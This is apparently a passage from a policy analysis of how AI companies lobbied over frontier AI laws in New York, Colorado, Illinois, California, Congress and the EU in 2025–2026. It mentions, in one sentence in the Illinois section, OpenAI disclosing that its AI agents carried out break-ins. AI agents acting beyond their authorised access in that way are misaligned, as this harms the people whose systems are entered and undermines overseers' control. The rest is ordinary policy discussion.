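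A wish to match California explains more of the rewrite, including the revenue test, the shared definitions and most of the cut in penalties. But it does not rule out industry influence, because companies also wanted uniform rules, and Hochul could have matched California's definitions without matching its fines.

Legislators still kept several important provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the final act remains stricter than California's in places. It gives a state office the power to add rules, which a company that had dictated the rewrite would be unlikely to allow. The result looks like a bargain in which the industry's side gained most on penalties and coverage.

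The bargaining process probably helped the industry. Legislators had already voted for the strict version in public, and the later talks between the governor and legislative leaders attracted less attention. Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts that business will do well under these conditions. Hochul could also veto the whole act, which gave its sponsors a strong reason to settle.

### Colorado's retreat

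Colorado is a weaker test of frontier developers' influence because its rules cover much more of the economy. Alston & Bird (2026) explain that the 2024 Colorado AI Act covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and similar matters. It bound organisations that used these systems as well as the companies that developed them, so an employer with no connection to a frontier laboratory could have good reason to oppose it.

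Colorado's AI act never took effect in its original form. Its start date was delayed from February to June 2026. Lowenstein Sandler notes that industry criticized the act heavily, and xAI challenged it in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and focuses on telling people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it also gives consumers certain rights and requires documentation. Companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects. But the new law's coverage is stricter in one respect, because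 small businesses that use these tools lose their exemption.

Many pressures favoured a looser law, so we can't tell from the outcome how much lobbying contributed. Polis had voiced concerns in 2024, long before the court order, and called for revisions before the act took effect, according to the National Law Review (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that a bipartisan legislative committee recommended the changes. It traces that committee to wider worries about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's attempts to override state laws and a European agreement to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. The European agreement came in May 2026, too late to have started a process that ended the same month.

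Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original act and its replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the new version had broad support from both parties. Rodriguez may have come to prefer a simpler law or accepted a weaker one because a court might strike down the original.

### Why Illinois went further than California

Illinois started from California's model and made it stricter. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two state laws. Several things could explain why Illinois legislators were able to require an audit when California's had not.

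California already required large developers to write safety frameworks from January 2026, so Illinois was mainly asking them to pay someone to check documents they already had. A state that acted first would have imposed the cost of both the framework and the audit.

The industry was also divided. The trade associations opposed SB 315, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for the audits, had accepted it. By Culpepper's reasoning, officials defer less to business when it is divided.

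Illinois also had less to lose if AI companies left, because few frontier developers have their main offices there. Newsom had to consider 32 leading AI companies in California, so a threat to leave would carry less weight in Illinois. No letter or statement shows that this affected Illinois legislators' decisions, but it would help explain why their state could go further.

In WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker says that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but have been unwilling. Their inaction explains why Illinois passed a law, but not the audit requirement, because Congress had passed no frontier law when California and New York acted either.

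The Illinois bill went to Governor Pritzker on 26 June 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and he signed it on 6 July. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins only later that month, so public alarm about runaway AI agents is not a good explanation for the law.

Even a state with few AI developers can affect how developers work elsewhere. Capitol News Illinois reports that legislators estimated California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to abandon that market or to write a separate safety framework for each state. One state's audit can therefore reveal problems in models that people use across the country.

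The audit in Illinois's SB 315 is still weaker than the one in SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed. Under SB 1047, auditors would have followed state rules to check whether a developer had met the law's requirements, including its duty to take reasonable care. Under SB 315, they check whether a company has kept to its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A developer that promised little could therefore pass the Illinois audit even if it would have failed California's.

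### California's second approach to audits

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that make outside checks easier to arrange. OpenAI and Anthropic backed them. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These laws set rules for auditors rather than requiring anyone to hire one, so they are a smaller step than the yearly audit in SB 1047.

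SB 813 resembles Ball's proposal for private bodies that certify developers, and raises the same worry that companies will choose the most lenient assessor. The register could reduce that risk if the state removes auditors who fall below its standards. Otherwise, registration might only make weak assessments look credible.

The developers may have supported the bill partly because a trusted assessment could reassure customers and courts, and partly because it could help them persuade legislators that no stricter rule was needed. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, gave safety as his reason. In his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he cites that week's news about the dangers of AI agents and says that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act. By then the summer's incidents had made AI safety harder for a governor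 to ignore, so the companies' support may not have been decisive.

### Whether a strict first bill made a moderate one possible

Senator Wiener's SB 53 came a year after his SB 1047 and reused the parts that had caused the least trouble, such as published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. He and his opponents had already spent months finding out which clauses developers would fight. Anthropic said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 before endorsing SB 53. Newsom had also written in his SB 1047 veto message that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California would not abandon its responsibility. That public commitment would have made a second veto harder to defend.

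A strict bill can also make developers more willing to accept a mild one. Suppose a mild law would cost a company $1 million and a strict one $10 million. If the company thinks defeating the mild law leaves a 30% chance of the strict one, fighting it has an expected cost of $3 million, so it should accept the mild law. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost falls to $500,000 and the company should fight.

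This reasoning fits New York better than California. Hochul had a strict bill on her desk that she could have signed unchanged, so developers had good reason to accept a milder version. Newsom had already vetoed California's strict bill, so developers had less reason to fear he would sign another like it.

Other developments could have made SB 53 possible even without SB 1047. The Assembly committee noted in 2024 that developers already claimed to carry out much of the risk assessment that SB 1047 required. As they published more of their own safety policies, a law requiring such policies became easier to follow. The academics' report also gave Newsom an expert basis for acting. By July 2025, an early version of SB 53 had passed the Senate 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). But SB 1047 had also passed the Senate almost unanimously,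 so a lack of support among legislators had never been the main obstacle.

The other states do not show that starting with a strict bill works reliably. Colorado first enacted strict rules, then replaced them before they took effect. Illinois added audits to an approach California had already tested, so California's moderate law helped produce a stricter one in Illinois.

California also lost time by starting with a strict bill. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its audits would have begun in January 2026. The first compulsory frontier AI audits in any state will now begin in Illinois in January 2028, with weaker requirements for developers.

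## The campaign to override state AI laws from Washington

Illinois added audits to California's approach, and the next state may add other requirements. A developer that wants to stop this can fight each state's bill separately or ask Congress to override all the state laws.

Suppose ten states consider an audit law and each has a 30% chance of passing one. The chance that none of them passes it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and one state's audit may be enough to change how a company tests a model it sells everywhere. The six-hurdle federal bill in the earlier example had a 26% chance of becoming law. That is low, but far better than the 3% chance of stopping all ten state bills, and a single federal win would settle the matter in all fifty states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills of every kind in 2025, of which 131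 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Full preemption also sets a ceiling, because no state can demand more than Congress does. The table shows how a federal deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents would affect three states' deadlines.

| State deadline | With full preemption | With floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
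| 24 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Full preemption loosens the rule in the first state and tightens it in the third. If Congress sets no deadline, full preemption loosens the rule in all three.

### One rulebook or fifty

Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, wants a consistent national standard. He points to online safety laws that make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If those requirements truly conflict, a company cannot comply with both. Schruers also fears that states will define AI products differently, and that small businesses will pull out of states where compliance is too hard. Differing definitions would burden a small firm with customers in many states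 more than they would burden Google. Supporters of preemption also argue that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

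Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, replies that states acted because Congress had not. He argues that states can try different rules, give Congress examples to build on, and respond sooner when the technology changes, and that a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the courts. Companies would then get close to a single standard without anyone losing protection.

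Both arguments are weaker for frontier rules than for AI in general. The state laws mostly overlap rather than conflict. California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions and exempt small firms from the heavier duties, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. State experiments are less attractive here because a catastrophe wouldn't stay within one state. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington, and child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. It is harder to tell whether Congress would pass a rule as strong as the state rules it displaced.

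### How a ten-year ban lost by 99 votes to 1

The first attempt to override state AI laws offered no federal rules in their place. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it, which would have been enough to defeat it. The clause is a strong example of Culpepper's quiet politics, since it took up only a few lines in a bill that was discussed mainly for its effect on taxes and health care.

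The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep the proposed ban on state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also supported it. Frontier developers disagreed about the ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly.

Senate rules allow a budget bill to include only measures that affect federal money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. This satisfied the Senate's rules official, but it gave states a financial reason to object in addition to the constitutional one.

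Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the ban, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had already opposed it. Governors and attorneys general can organise more easily than the scattered public because there are few of them and the ban would have taken away their own powers. Senators also have to work with them at home. Child-safety groups warned that states would be unable to act when a chatbot harmed a child, a danger that any parent could understand.

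Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sought a compromise. Her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents saw that companies could use the condition to attack the exempted laws in court. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to delete the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

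The contest was closer than the 99 votes to remove the ban suggest. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members on the Democratic side wanted the ban removed, they needed only four Republicans to join them. Once the ban was sure to lose, the remaining senators had little reason to vote for an unpopular clause, and even Cruz voted to delete it. The vote therefore doesn't show that all 99 senators opposed preemption.

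The ban's breadth probably hurt it most. A company worried about audits had no particular need to suspend laws protecting musicians' voices, but the ban covered those laws too, which brought their defenders into the fight. Lobbying also couldn't give a senator an answer when a governor from her own party asked what the state would get in return. Later versions made exemptions for the groups that had helped defeat this one, especially child-safety campaigners.

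### The defence bill and the executive order

In the autumn of 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump publicly backed the idea, and Leading the Future, a super PAC funded largely by AI investors and executives, announced a $10 million campaign for a national standard. Republican governors objected again, and the House leaders dropped the idea in early December. A defence bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have had to win over Democrats as well as dissenting Republicans. The act Congress passed dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

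Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order could direct federal officials but could not repeal state laws, which only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised can displace.

The order instead puts pressure on states. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and asked agencies to consider withholding other grants. Sacks said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone.

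This exemption did not win over the earlier opponents. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states", and California's Gavin Newsom accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called the order "entirely unenforceable". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that Congress had already refused twice.

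Federal threats can stop a state AI law without a court ruling. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may have caused the bill's defeat, although state senators could have had their own doubts.

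Fiefia's AI bill didn't stop him from winning the Republican primary in June, when he beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%. Primary voters had other things to consider, so the result is weak evidence that they liked the bill, but it should reassure Republican legislators who think that defying the White House on AI would end their careers.

### A framework and a legal theory

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework did not itself override any state law. CCIA welcomed its urgency, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

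Trump's December order had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under the statement, Colorado's AI Act and similar laws would be "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Implied preemption means that federal law overrides a state law even though Congress didn't explicitly say so.

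EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is only an agency's view of the law, and judges can reject it. The commission used Colorado's act as its example, but Colorado had already replaced that act in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. The commission's theory is less useful against frontier laws, because a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident doesn't require a model to change its answers.

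### What the FRONTIER Act would trade for preemption

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, brought preemption back to Congress with a June 2026 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which offered new federal rules for developers in return for a three-year limit on state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the state laws it discussed, including Illinois's, would survive. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the preemption clause in court, a reasonable fear given that lawyers and reporters disagree about what it covers.

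Seven weeks after the draft, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose preemption was narrower but had no end date. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind of statute the clause targets.

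In most respects the federal duties would be stricter than the state ones they replaced. The bill's heavier duties, including a yearly audit, would apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These thresholds would cover laboratories that spend heavily but have little revenue, which California's $500 million revenue test excludes. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate, which Illinois's audits do not assess. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

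The text has some looser parts that a summary would not reveal:

- The bar on state duties has no delayed start, while developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. States could lose the power to enforce theirs before the federal ones were due.
- Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Coverage could therefore shrink by regulation, and only Congress could widen it.
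- Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who expected enormous benefits could accept a considerable danger.
- The clause on incident reports mentions any "AI model", not just frontier models. On a plain reading, a state could not require a smaller developer to report a safety incident, even though the federal duty wouldn't apply to that developer either.

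Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the bill's preemption and its lack of a whistleblower channel. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support. Its absence proves little, but a trade group that wanted only uniformity should have found much to like in the bill. Schruers has said that preemption "for its own sake" is not the objective, and his response to strict federal duties would be a good test of that claim.

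### A promise instead of a law

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

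The accord is voluntary and not backed by any statute. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026), but a company that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment under the accord, not a fine. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own published framework breaks the law. The accord also leaves state laws in place, so it doesn't exempt companies from the Illinois audit. It could still help companies in Congress if they persuade legislators that a promise to hire auditors makes a legal duty unnecessary.

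### Trahan's floor

After the November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. It replaces the bar on state duties with floor preemption, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

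A federal minimum that states can exceed would deny the industry much of what it wanted. A developer that sells one model nationwide would still have to satisfy the strictest state, and more states could keep raising the standard. Companies already meet the minimum in California, and they would not get the cap on state rules that they sought.

Trahan's proposal would also lead to legal disputes, because a state law can be stricter than the federal one in some parts and looser in others. Suppose a state required audits every three months but let developers choose unlicensed auditors. Someone would have to decide whether that was more protective than a federal requirement for audits by a licensed verifier every six months, and a company could challenge the decision in court. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November, so it wasn't clear who would decide or whether they would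 compare whole laws or single clauses.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress began, although the provisions the article described came from the June draft. H.R. 9925 had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but neither chamber had passed it. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Trahan could then introduce her version in a House that her party controls. That bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the signature of the president, who has spent a year trying to weaken the state laws it would protect.

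## Industry pressure on the European Union's rules

The European Union (EU) has had binding rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025, a month before California enacted SB 53. Its AI Act states most duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice and technical standards. A company that loses an argument over the law can therefore try again while experts write those documents, or when lawmakers amend the act.

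Lobbyists in Brussels rely less on elections than lobbyists in Washington. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and voters don't elect its officials. Members of the European Parliament are elected, but campaign money matters much less than in the United States, and Europe has nothing like a super PAC.

National governments matter more, because their ministers vote on EU laws in the Council. A law normally needs support from at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population, so they need only one more government to block a law. A start-up that wins over its own government can gain a powerful ally without spending money on elections.

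### What OpenAI and three governments wanted

The AI Act puts many of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. General-purpose models don't fit this scheme easily, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. During the negotiations, lawmakers considered treating such systems as high-risk regardless of how they were used.

In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). GPT-3 was the precursor to ChatGPT. OpenAI added in the paper that it already barred especially risky uses and monitored applications built with its tools. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on model developers, wanting the strictest requirements to fall on companies that chose to use AI for a high-risk purpose.

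TIME magazine obtained the paper through freedom of information requests. In an investigation reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, TIME found that several amendments OpenAI had proposed later appeared in the text Parliament approved in June 2023. That text didn't class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It set a shorter list of requirements for "foundation models", roughly what the final act calls general-purpose models. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* says OpenAI had encouraged this separate category and concludes that the company's lobbying succeeded.

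The documents don't prove that OpenAI caused the change. OpenAI had sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, but the June text was Parliament's, and two much larger companies wanted something similar. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its comments. This suggests that officials lacked information they needed, though it doesn't make OpenAI's advice neutral.

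Parliament still had to agree on a final text with the Council. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe reported that developers would have published data sheets describing their models, bias study results and intended uses. TechInformed quotes the three governments as saying that the act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Google and Microsoft had made much the same argument.

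Critics blamed two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, the former French digital minister. Start-ups like these could warn that heavy obligations would leave Europe dependent on American models. Google could hardly make that argument, yet it would also have gained from the looser rules. The governments might have protected these companies even without lobbying. News coverage can't show whether lobbying influenced them, because the Reuters articles that Birhane and colleagues coded seldom mentioned it.

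Supporters of strict rules lobbied too. On 28 November, AI experts warned the German government in a letter that dropping foundation models from the law would be a historic failure. The table compares the requests with the final act.

| Request | Final act |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves (OpenAI) | High-risk duties depend on use, but developers of general-purpose models have separate duties |
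| Regulate uses, not the technology (three governments) | Regulates both |
| Codes of conduct instead of prescriptive duties (three governments) | Legal duties, with a code of practice as one way to show compliance |
| No sanctions at first (three governments) | Fines from August 2026, a year after the duties began |

The three governments did not get their main demand, since the duties are legally binding. The year without fines resembles what they asked for, although lawmakers may have included it only to give companies and the new regulator time to prepare.

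### Two tiers and a lower threshold

The final act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

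The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's online copy of the current *Article 51*. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the European law has no revenue test. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the heavier European duties but not under California's law, whatever its developer's revenue. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a model that meets the European threshold at tens of millions of euros.

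The Commission can also place a smaller model in the upper tier if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can change the threshold as technology advances, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (or six, if either extends the period). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the European text lets officials lower the threshold as well as raise it. This flexibility could keep the law up to date, but it also gives companies a reason to keep lobbying over a threshold few voters will hear about.

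The penalties are much heavier than those in the American states. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### A code that companies could sign or refuse

The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the act's duties for general-purpose AI models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, according to *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025). That left developers 23 days before the duties began.

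Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, urged companies to sign the Code. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Her remark is limited evidence that companies weakened the Code, because the stakeholders included people outside the developers and she was trying to win signatures. The Code's successive drafts, as with SB 1047, and records of who met the drafters would be better evidence.

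Signing the code of practice also brings rewards that other developers don't get, much like Olson's selective incentives. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reports that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The administration was thus defending its national companies in Brussels, as the French and German governments had done two years earlier.

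Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed. A later European Commission list names 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta must still obey the act, but it has to show its compliance another way.

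xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Its objections were therefore not mainly about frontier safety, a difference that a simple count of signatures would hide.

### Who writes the technical standards

The Code may matter less once technical standards exist. Developers of systemic-risk models can rely on a code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy of the provisions. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, but the Code gives no such presumption.

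For example, the act requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't say how long outside testers should have. A standards committee might choose two weeks or three months. A company that gave testers that long would have a strong defence if the Commission later called its testing inadequate, even though no elected politician had voted on the figure.

Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run an AI committee called JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates such standards work. According to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025), the group counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. Together they made up 55% of the committee.

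Outsiders can't easily check this count. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reproduces the group's complaint that JTC 21 publishes no list of participants. The EU's transparency register doesn't provide one either, because it covers organisations that lobby EU institutions rather than members of private standards bodies. Even an accurate count wouldn't show who wrote a particular clause or whether the companies wanted the same thing.

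Independent researchers have raised similar concerns. Most of the experts in a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw prohibitive barriers to civil-society groups taking part in standard-setting, including the time required and the dominance of industry voices. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They want the Commission to issue "common specifications" itself when standards are politically contentious. Officials would then be responsible for the result, though they would still need technical advice.

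The Commission already has some control over the standards. Its *General FAQ* says that its officials attend JTC 21 meetings but do not draft the standards, and that it reviews each finished standard before giving it legal effect. It can therefore reject a weak standard, but doing so would cause more delay. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's oversight of the process after Corporate Europe Observatory complained.

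For frontier models, the problem is mostly a future one. Yeung describes JTC 21's current standards as rules for high-risk AI systems, so developers of general-purpose models still rely on the Code. Companies that want a lenient standard later have good reason to join JTC 21 early, while few others are paying attention.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

Late standards have already helped to postpone part of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

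The preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to national authorities that were not ready. If late standards can delay the rules, companies on a standards committee may have an incentive to work slowly. That doesn't prove that any of them did, since the subject is difficult and companies don't control how quickly governments set up their authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new law's dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, which weakens the incentive.

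The delay mainly helps banks, employers, manufacturers and the companies that sell them AI systems, rather than frontier developers. Like Colorado's retreat, it is therefore weak evidence of frontier developers' influence.

The Omnibus made some rules stricter. It bans AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban began on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The office can inspect the premises of companies that build AI systems on their own models, and can impose daily penalties on those that don't cooperate.

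The Omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models and the 10²⁵ threshold. But it removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. This slightly helps companies such as Meta, because formal approval might have given the Code more force against developers that refused to sign it.

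### Enforcement with a small staff

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines. How strict the rules are in practice now depends partly on how often it uses these powers.

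The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules.

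Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A small unit facing some of the world's richest companies could settle for modest commitments, much like the overburdened agency in Groll and O'Halloran's model. The preamble to the Omnibus says the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent expert staff, but it leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations. A government that wanted weaker enforcement against its national developer could press for a smaller budget in those negotiations without reopening the AI Act.

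## Campaign money and voters in the 2026 midterm elections

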